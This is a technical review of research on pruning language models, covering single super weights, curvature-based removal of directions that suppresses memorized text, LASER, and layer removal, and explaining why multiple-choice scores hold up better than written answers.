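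The broadest comparison suggests that pruning may not damage abilities in a fixed order. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted the smallest 30% of weights from twelve models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They measured how much probability each model still gave to correct reference answers in mathematics, code and question answering, which avoids counting lucky guesses. The ability that suffered most differed between model series, and the size of the damage varied by a factor of about 100. In smaller Pythia models, mathematics and code got steadily worse with more pruning, while question answering improved at some sparsities and got worse at others. Some of this may be noise, because there were only 64 questions per ability. But a general rule that hard tasks fail first, or that facts fail first, should have been visible across twelve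 models.

### Longer training

Sengupta and colleagues found that the performance of Llama 3.2 3B dropped sharply when they removed less than 20% of the model, while older and larger models such as LLaMA-13B held up until 30–40% was removed. A natural explanation is that developers now train small models on far more text, so fewer of their weights are unused.

The collapse of recent models under magnitude pruning seems to fit the idea that more training per weight leaves fewer weights to spare. In *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026), deleting the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes left LLaMA-2-7B with a perplexity of 14.9, LLaMA-3-8B with 311 and Qwen2.5-7B with 395. Meta trained LLaMA-3 on several times as much text as LLaMA-2. But within the Qwen2.5 family, perplexity was 23 for the model with 14 billion weights, 19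 for 32 billion and 734 for 72 billion. The largest model should have had the most weights to spare, so something other than the amount of training per weight must also matter.

Experiments that vary training directly are rarer. Jaiswal and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on 60% to 100% of a collection of books, and the versions that saw more of it were easier to prune. All versions trained for 50,000 steps, so the experiment changed the variety of the text but not the length of training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compared models at different stages of pre-training and found that longer training made them more sensitive to the same amount of random noise added to their weights. This makes it plausible that long training leaves less room for pruning, although adding noise to all weights is different from setting the smallest ones to zero. The result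 is also another case in which damage not specific to small weights does more harm to models that have learned more.

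## Experiments on single critical weights and low-curvature directions

Deleting weights in bulk measures how much of a model can be removed before its scores fall, but not what any particular weight does. Other experiments target the most and least important parts of a model. Deleting a single critical weight can ruin the model's output. Removing certain patterns that span a whole weight matrix hardly changes the average loss, but the model loses a few abilities.

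### One weight out of seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model began to write gibberish, and its perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest others, some of them larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08. They call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and none has more than six.

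Llama-7B's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, not far above the roughly 29% expected from guessing. The largest drop was on LAMBADA, from 73.5% to 0.5%. In that test, the model must predict the last word of a passage without being given options.

Every super weight that Yu and colleagues list is in the matrix through which feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream, usually in an early layer. Each one sets how strongly one neuron changes one coordinate of the stream. That neuron already has a large activation at one position in the text, and multiplying it by the super weight produces a number far larger than almost any other in the stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so this number stays the same size through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shrank this number by 75%.

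The deletion also shifted probability towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original Llama-7B gave "cold" an 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 LAMBADA passages, the average probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold.

To test whether losing the huge number in the stream accounts for the damage, Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and then restored only that number. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven scores match the unpruned model's to the second decimal, although perplexity was still above 700, so those two may be copying errors. On the other five tests, the model recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. The super weight must therefore also act in some other way, perhaps through its smaller effects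 at other positions in the text.

Finding a super weight takes a single prompt. Each output of the matrix is a sum of weights times inputs. If one weight and its input are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum, and a spike appears in both the input and the output of the matrix. The input spike's position gives the weight's column, and the output spike's position gives its row. Ordinary pruning is unlikely to remove a super weight. Wanda's score is based on the same product, so it should rank super weights near the top and keep them, and magnitude pruning should keep them because they are large.

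### The replication on ten models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion on ten models. For five, they used published super-weight positions, which come from activation spikes, and for the rest they took the two largest weights. ARC-Easy is a set of four-option school science questions.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
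|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 super weights | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
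| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The original finding holds up well. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights multiplied perplexity by 3,663. But size alone does not identify a critical weight. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet deleting them made no measurable difference.

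Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that not all language models suffer this kind of collapse. Their experiment can't establish that, because the unaffected models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses. Llama-3-8B collapsed while its close relative Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not, which suggests that the difference comes from how the researchers chose the weights. A search for activation spikes in the five unaffected models would show whether they have super weights.

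### Gibberish and correct answers from the same model

After the deletion, OLMo-7B had a perplexity of 42,024. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so it predicted text little better than a model that gives every token the same probability. It still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the model kept about 73% of its original margin above chance.

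This is possible because the test compares only four answers and takes the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. The probability of the right answer can fall from one in ten to one in a million, and the model is still scored as correct if the three wrong answers are even less likely. When generating text, the model must choose from the whole vocabulary, where thousands of irrelevant tokens may now be more likely than the right one.

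OLMo-7B's accuracy may have dropped less mainly because the replication deleted only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for it. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the model's larger capacity, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large, and both fell to the level of guessing.

A similar split appeared in one mixture-of-experts model. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post for the company Ceramic AI, Wesel (2025) searched four such models for super weights and deleted the candidates. Three of the models still wrote coherent text. The fourth, Qwen3-MoE, lost three weights and produced strings of asterisks and repeated words, but it still scored above chance on a sample of 570 MMLU questions. The three weights are in the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies as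 critical. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its message at once, because the deletion had made the end-of-message token much more likely.

The unchanged weights still hold nearly everything the model learned, and restoring the deleted weights brings all of it back. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-MoE, the multiple-choice scores show that some useful computation continues without the deleted weights. In these models, much of an ability survives but cannot reach the written output. For the models that fell to chance on both kinds of test, the scores can't show whether the intermediate computation survived.

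Critical weights are also a poor choice of weights to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, and the model's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of random weights in the matrices that hold most of the super weights raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though in a single run.

### Measuring curvature along directions

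Wesel found large activation spikes even in the models where no single weight seemed critical. Such spikes can depend on many weights acting together. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) links unusually large token vectors to a direction, meaning a particular combination of input coordinates. A weight matrix also has directions, each a pattern of changes to many entries at once. Such a pattern can matter even if no single entry stands out.

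In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked these directions by how sharply the loss curves along them. Like Optimal Brain Damage, their method starts from the second derivatives of the loss. But a matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ second derivatives, so they used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). The procedure has six steps.

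1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each token, record the vector a that enters the matrix and the gradient g, which measures how the loss changes with each of the matrix's outputs. The loss here uses a target token sampled from the model's own predictions.
2. Average these into two covariance matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] for the activations and G = E[ggᵀ] for the gradients.
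3. On one token, the slope of the loss with respect to weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The curvature is approximately the average product of two such slopes. K-FAC treats activations and gradients as independent, so that this average splits in two: E[gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ] ≈ Gᵢₖ Aⱼₗ. Two matrices with 116 million entries between them now stand in for 1.6 × 10¹⁵ numbers.
4. Compute the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ. Each pair gives a direction uᵢvⱼᵀ, a matrix of the same shape as W, and the curvature along it is λᵢμⱼ.
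5. Rewrite W as a sum of these directions, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ measures how much of each direction W contains.
6. Sort the directions by λᵢμⱼ, which the paper calls curvature mass. Keep them from the top until they hold a chosen share of the total, set the other Cᵢⱼ to zero, and add up what remains.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four directions have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature mass means keeping only the direction with curvature 12 and removing the other three. Cutting 40% of the curvature mass can therefore remove far more than 40% of the directions.

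The matrix A is, up to a constant, the one that SparseGPT computes from its calibration data. SparseGPT weights errors in all of a layer's outputs equally, while G accounts for how much the model's loss depends on each output. Unlike SparseGPT, the ranking also ignores how much of a direction W contains. Under the same approximation, removing a direction raises the loss by ½ λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so removing a flat direction can still do considerable damage if Cᵢⱼ is large. The edit is meant to show what the flat directions were doing, and it saves no memory in itself because it leaves few exact zeros in the matrix.

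### Why rarely used directions look flat

Earlier research linked memorized examples to high curvature. If a model has stored a passage word for word, a small change to the relevant weights makes the loss on that passage rise sharply. Merullo and colleagues suppressed memorized text by removing the directions of lowest curvature, which at first seems to conflict with the earlier research.

This happens because K-FAC averages curvature over all inputs. Suppose one direction matters only for a single passage in 10,000, where its curvature is 100, and another has a curvature of 1 on every input. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1, so the first direction looks 100 times flatter even though it is 100 times sharper on that passage.

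Averaging curvature over examples dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples, much as Wanda's score and perplexity dilute the effect of a weight that matters on rare tokens. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling out in the average, but strictly speaking they can't cancel, because no example contributes negative curvature.

Measurements on OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented model with seven billion weights, fit this account. At the input to the feed-forward block of layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

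### Which abilities the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. They chose these layers and this threshold by searching for settings that suppress memorized text without much harm to the model overall. To test memorization, they gave the model 64 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test set used the endings of famous quotations.

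| Kind of task | Retention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article, 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Questions without a source | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article, 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Famous quotations, 99.9% → 16.1% |

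The TriviaQA comparison is the most useful because it tests similar facts with and without an article to read. Accuracy fell 4 points with the article and 13 without it. Jin and colleagues found the same gap when they pruned individual weights, so the gap doesn't depend on deleting small entries.

The ranges come from selected tests, and some tasks fall outside them. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score, and counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Retention percentages also understate the loss on multiple-choice tests, because some correct answers are guesses. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, which is 68% of the original score but only about 43% of the original margin above chance.

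Damage of a similar size does not always produce the same ranking of tasks. The curvature edit raised perplexity on general text from 19.04 to 22.84, and the paper compares it with BalancedSubnet, an edit that raised perplexity to 23.59. BalancedSubnet learns which individual feed-forward weights to switch off so that a model forgets a given set of passages. It retained 90% of the GSM8K score and 98% of the TriviaQA score, compared with 66% and 83% for the curvature edit. But it reduced the score for sorting words from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left that score unchanged.

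So two edits that raised perplexity by similar amounts damaged different abilities. This is evidence against the idea that damage always impairs performance on the hardest tasks first, and the Junk DNA study lacked this kind of matched comparison. The comparison is imperfect because BalancedSubnet's training explicitly protects performance on ordinary text. A closer control would remove random directions from the same three layers until perplexity rose by the same amount.

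Some memorized text remained. When Merullo and colleagues varied where in a passage the prompt began, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed memories, and they expect further training could bring some back.

### Arithmetic and rare facts

The damage can be as narrow as one wrong sum, as in a GSM8K problem that asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, wrote "20 + 80 + 160", and answered 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps but answered 220.

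This answer gets no credit, although the model understood the question, chose the right operations and did two multiplications correctly. The drop from 67.5% to 44.7% on GSM8K therefore doesn't mean that the model's ability to plan a solution fell by a third. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's answers stay this close to the original, so we can't tell from this example how much of the drop comes from arithmetic alone. The BigBench-Hard results also suggest that the edit particularly harms arithmetic, since the largest losses there were in arithmetic and counting. Removing whole layers tends to damage arithmetic too.

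The apparent gains in logic need similar care. On Boolean expressions, the edited model answered 12 more of 250 questions correctly. In the paper's example, "False or not (True) and False", the correct answer is False. The original model answered True and the edited model answered False, but both wrongly worked out that "False or not (True)" is True. The original model then joined this to the last "False" with "or", while the edited model correctly used "and", and anything joined to False with "and" is False. The edited model therefore reached the right answer despite a mistake in its working, which will often happen when there are only two possible answers.

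Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones, as the averaging argument predicts. On a set of 26 relations, such as a country and its largest city, accuracy for the most frequent relations changed by only a few points. For companies and their chief executives, one of the least frequent relations, accuracy fell by 78% relative to the original. The frequency ranking is approximate because it is inferred from how an earlier OLMo model represents each relation, not counted directly in the training text.

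### What a flat direction may contain

The same edit damages both arithmetic and memorization in a language model, but Merullo and colleagues warn against concluding from this that arithmetic is a form of memorization. Uncommon directions could hold precise and sophisticated structure that serves only a few inputs. They cite research suggesting that models add numbers by a trigonometric method, and other research suggesting that models use a collection of narrow rules of thumb. Either mechanism would appear to have low curvature if few tokens in the sample required addition.

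Average curvature reflects both how often a direction matters and how much it matters each time. It doesn't distinguish a stored phone number from a procedure for long division if both are equally rare in the text. Recomputing the curvature on arithmetic problems alone would help separate frequency from content. If the directions that the edit removed now ranked near the top, their low rank on general text would mostly reflect how rare arithmetic is there. Those directions could still hold either a method or a table of answers, and a test on sums that never occur in the training data would help determine which.

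Small errors also matter more in exact calculation than in other tasks. A small error can turn 260 into 220, while in an essay it might replace one adjective with another. This may explain some of arithmetic's apparent dependence on flat directions. But BalancedSubnet preserved 90% of the GSM8K score at a slightly higher perplexity, so sensitivity to small errors can't fully explain that dependence.

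### Better answers after removal

Removing flat directions can also improve a model. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, which the model could learn only by memorizing. Before the edit, the model gave the false label for 81.6% of those images and the true one for 10.5%. After the edit, these figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The model could already recognize most of the mislabeled photographs, but the memorized labels had been overriding the correct answers.

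A similar effect had already appeared in language models. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, each with its own strength:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The strengths σᵢ are called singular values, and the directions uᵢ and vᵢ here are computed from the matrix alone, without data. The LASER method keeps the strongest patterns in one chosen matrix and deletes the rest, often more than 90% of them. In GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, this raised accuracy on CounterFact, a test of factual recall, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Editing several layers raised it to 29.2%. Perplexity on the training data rose slightly, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. The gains came from editing feed-forward matrices in later layers, while the same edit in early layers hurt performance.

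The improvement was largest for facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data, which seems to contradict the finding that removing flat directions harms rare facts most. But Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix, layer and amount of removal separately for each model and test, using 20% of the questions, and reported accuracy on the rest. Such a search will find a helpful edit if one exists, but it doesn't show what a typical removal does or how much the chosen edit harms other tasks. Merullo and colleagues instead chose one edit to suppress memorized text and then measured its effects on everything else.

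The gains also varied widely. Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, and GPT-J fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on the harder questions of HotPotQA. Some of the larger gains may reflect a change in bias towards one answer. On a two-choice test of reasoning about beliefs, RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1% before the edit, which is below chance. The identical scores suggest that both models gave the same answer to every question. LASER raised RoBERTa to 41.8% and GPT-J to 38.3%.

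Before LASER, the model's answers to many of the CounterFact questions that LASER corrected were words like "the" or "of". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in". The original model gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After LASER, the probabilities were 2.7% and 30.0%. But the original model continued with "the north of Spain", so it already had the country right. It also produced "Spain" without LASER when "the country of" was added to the prompt. CounterFact scores only the next token, so it counts an answer that begins with "the" as wrong. At least some of LASER's gains therefore come from facts that the original model could already produce, but not as the next token.

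Chen and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on a small task where the right answer is known. In each sequence, a trigger token is followed either by a token that the model can copy from earlier in the sequence or, half the time, by a fixed generic token. The full model predicted the generic token about half the time. When they removed the second feed-forward block, the model gave the copied token a probability of about 98%. Attention had learned to copy, while the feed-forward block had learned that the generic token often follows the trigger. The full model's predictions matched its training data, so removing the block helped only on a test that never accepts the generic token.

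Merullo and colleagues warn that deleting weak singular patterns can produce text with missing function words, such as "the", which benchmark scores don't reveal. However, they saw only two examples of odd text in their own samples.

LASER's benefit for reasoning depends on how many worked examples the prompt includes. Chen and colleagues applied it to three models and tested them on GSM8K with different numbers of examples.

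| Model | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

All three models improved when the prompt had one worked example but got worse when it had the usual eight. Worked examples show a model what form its answer should take, so the edit may have compensated for the lack of examples more than it improved reasoning.

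## Experiments that remove whole layers or experts

LASER and the curvature edit changed a few matrices and kept every layer. Removing a whole layer is much cruder because it deletes all of the layer's weights, whatever their size or curvature. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and each deletion removes more than 800 million weights. Yet Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed over 40% of that model's layers before its MMLU score collapsed.

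### Selecting layers by similarity

If a block of layers adds little to the residual stream, the stream points in nearly the same direction after the block as before it, and the layers above would receive almost the same input without it. Gromov and colleagues measured the change in direction with the angular distance

d = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖) )

The vector x enters the block and the vector y leaves it. The distance d is 0 when x and y point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers averaged d over sample texts, removed the block of n consecutive layers with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side of the gap. In most experiments they then trained the model briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing.

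With healing, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as the models lost layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45–55% of layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. The average loss on web text rose slowly and steadily throughout, and barely changed at the point where MMLU scores collapsed.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last one, without measuring any distances. Before healing, Llama-2-70B pruned in this way did poorly on every test. After healing, it scored almost as well as the model pruned by similarity. A few hundred million tokens of web text are unlikely to have taught it the facts that MMLU tests. Much of that knowledge was probably still in the remaining layers, and healing seems to have mainly adapted the model to the new connection between layers,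 so that the knowledge could reach the output again.

### A layer that similarity gets wrong

Other researchers score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity of its input and output, which measures the same change in direction. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared this score with the effect of removing the layer. Layer 16 of OLMo looked nearly irrelevant by cosine similarity, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets and left the model guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The 66% is probably a share of the model's margin above chance, not a fall of 66 percentage points, because the paper's measure of relevance subtracts the guessing rate.

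A layer can have this effect if later layers amplify a small change it makes. Suppose the stream is (100, 0, 0). One layer adds 1 to the second coordinate, and a later layer computes the answer from that coordinate alone. Another layer adds 30 to the third coordinate, which no later layer uses. The first layer's score is about 0.00005 and the second's is about 0.042. Pruning by cosine similarity would therefore remove the first layer and keep the second, although only the first affects the answer.

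Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any dataset without repeated inputs, they can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong once it loses the layer with the lowest score. The score was of some use in the real models they tested, where the magnitude of its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They also report that it gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases and made large errors in 53.6%. A random ordering of 28 layers would give a layer the wrong rank 96.4% of the time, so the score hardly beat a random ordering at predicting exact ranks.

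A layer's importance also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of coding instructions. A layer's cosine similarity score, however, was about the same on every dataset.

### Knowledge or reasoning

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why MMLU scores held steady while the loss on web text rose. The deeper layers might matter more for reasoning than for storing facts, or they might matter only when a model has to write many tokens. To test these explanations, they ran Llama-2-70B on three more tasks. Its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers, but its score on a version of MMLU that asks for written working before the answer stayed flat over a wide range of pruning.

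This result doesn't fit a simple division between choosing an answer and writing one, because HellaSwag is multiple-choice and the second MMLU test requires writing. Gromov and colleagues took it as initial evidence that the deeper layers serve reasoning. The evidence has two weaknesses. The unpruned model scored only about 43% on MMLU with written working, against 69% without it, so its score had much less room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. The drop on HellaSwag also depends on how the layers are chosen. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, but ranked layers by how much accuracy fell on the task's own training set when each was removed. The model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone. This shows that HellaSwag doesn't need all the layers, but the removed ones may still matter for other tasks, because the model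 was tailored to this one.

### Multiple choice against written answers

He, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*. They removed either eight attention layers or eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B and did not train the model afterwards.

| Test | Original | 8 attention layers removed | 8 feed-forward layers removed |
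|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (choice) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| OpenBookQA (choice) | 47.0 | 46.8 | 41.2 |
| Winogrande (choice) | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K (written) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (written) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (written) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (written code) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (written code) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model without eight feed-forward layers kept most of its MMLU score but solved no GSM8K problems. Correcting for chance narrows this gap somewhat. Winogrande offers two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the model lost 7.7 of its 28.8 points above that, or 27%. On OpenBookQA it lost 26% of its points above chance.

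The coding results add little because the original model solved only eight of HumanEval's 164 problems (4.9%). The last two columns don't show that feed-forward layers matter more than attention layers, because removing eight feed-forward layers took out 1.4 billion weights, while removing eight attention layers took out only 0.3 billion. In a version of Mistral trained to search documents, the attention layers mattered more. Its average score fell from 58.9 to 53.4 without eight attention layers and to 56.8 without eight feed-forward layers. A network that has lost eight feed-forward layers can still produce useful internal representations of a text, at least after training for that purpose.

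### Softmax and drift

He and colleagues explain the gap in two steps. The first concerns the softmax function. Pruning changes each logit zᵢ by some amount Δzᵢ, and the new probability of token i is

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(Δzᵢ/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δzⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a number by which the program divides the logits before it applies softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because it cancels. What matters is how unevenly the logits move. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

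KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T²

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Cosine similarity between the old and new logits depends instead on how large the change is compared with the logits themselves. If the logits are large, a change can be small by that measure and still move the probabilities a long way.

If pruning changes the logits of two tokens from 20 and 19 to 19 and 20, the cosine similarity between the two pairs of logits is 0.999. But the probability of the first token falls from 73% to 27%, and the cosine similarity between the pairs of probabilities is only 0.65. By this measure, softmax amplifies the damage. He et al. found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where removing a single layer usually left the logits very similar but changed the probabilities much more.

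But softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so a program that always picks the most probable token would pick the same one from the logits, and the amplification has no effect on what the model writes. In the example, a multiple-choice test between the two tokens would also have gone wrong. Softmax matters when the program samples at random from the probabilities. Otherwise, the amplification mostly reflects the use of cosine similarity, which is insensitive to small differences between large logits.

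The number of competing tokens is a better explanation, as it was for OLMo-7B after the loss of two super weights. He and colleagues looked at the probabilities of the option letters in multiple-choice questions and found that these letters were usually not among the most likely next tokens, so the test compared tokens that the model would rarely have written. Pruning changed the top of the distribution considerably, but the order of the four letters often stayed the same.

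The second step in their account is that errors accumulate, because one wrong token can spoil everything the model writes after it. If a pruned model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, it completes a 100-token answer without one only 37% of the time. When He and colleagues removed eight attention layers from Qwen2.5-7B and compared its predictions with the original's, token by token, the predictions were close at the first token but diverged sharply afterwards. This measure exaggerates the damage, since two correct solutions in different words also diverge, but the pruned model did fail. Asked how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, it produced strings of digits and symbols. With eight feed-forward layers removed instead, it repeated "your and your". With only four layers of either kind removed, it still gave the correct answer,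 72.

### Arithmetic in a single token

If these two steps were the whole explanation, a pruned model should do well on any test that needs only one token from a short list. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test, with questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?". Only the digits 0 to 9 are allowed as answers, and the model is correct if it gives the right digit the highest probability. This is in effect a multiple-choice question with ten options, and the model writes no intermediate steps in which it could make a mistake.

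Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B caused large drops in accuracy on 200 such problems, and roughly the same layers mattered for GSM8K. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy across three model families fell to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing. So the length of the answers and the size of the vocabulary can't fully explain why pruned models fail at mathematics.

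The written answers show the same weakness. In one problem, Gary starts with 4 chickens, ends up with 8 times as many, and gets 6 eggs a day from each. A pruned model correctly found that he has 32 chickens, then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 = 2,448 (it is 2,548). The model planned the steps correctly but got both multiplications wrong, much like the wrong sum that followed the curvature edit.

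Looping and rambling don't account for these failures. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often each pruned model repeated sequences of four tokens. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent when the removed layer was in the region where removal hurt mathematics and code most. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made repetition much more common without lowering the scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it continued writing.

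Pruned models mismatched brackets in code. One wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one, so the program can't run. Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B made such errors much more frequent. Shrestha and colleagues counted them in programs the models wrote, so the results don't separate a lost skill from the effects of generating text as cleanly as the arithmetic test does. Still, mismatched brackets are a more specific failure than a general breakdown into nonsense.

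Even the arithmetic test doesn't show whether a model that ranks the wrong digit first has stopped computing the sum or still computes it in a form that the layers above the gap can't use. Training after pruning gives some indication, because brief training should repair a mismatch between the remaining layers more easily than it can rebuild a lost skill.

### What fine-tuning recovered

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the unpruned originals. The main experiments fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor and used QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the other weights fixed. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which layers to remove: by cosine similarity, from the end of the network backwards, or one at a time by the effect on a benchmark. The table gives retention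 for the version of each model with the best average on written tasks. XSUM tests one-sentence summaries of news articles, and the plus signs mark stricter versions of the coding tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average of written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 63% |
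| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 58% | 33% | 37% | 82% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 42% | 53% | 88% | 10% | 48% |

The gap persists after training in all four models. Guessing inflates the multiple-choice scores, but not enough to explain the gap. Correcting for guessing lowers Llama's 90% to roughly 84%, still well above 63%.

However, the written tasks differ from one another. Gemma and Qwen recovered most of their ability to summarize but much less of their ability to do mathematics or write code, which fits the view that pruning harms reasoning in particular. Llama recovered mathematics as well as it recovered summarizing, and only its code lagged behind. Mistral showed the opposite pattern to Gemma and Qwen, regaining 88% of its MBPP+ score but only 10% of its XSUM score. Llama also retained only 3% of its XSUM score when Shrestha and colleagues removed its last layers instead of those chosen by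 similarity. Which written ability survives seems to depend heavily on the model and on which layers it lost.

In a harder test of recovery, Shrestha and colleagues trained the pruned models on the task itself. Each unpruned model wrote eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set, about 60,000 per model, and the researchers trained all the remaining weights of its pruned version on most of them. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

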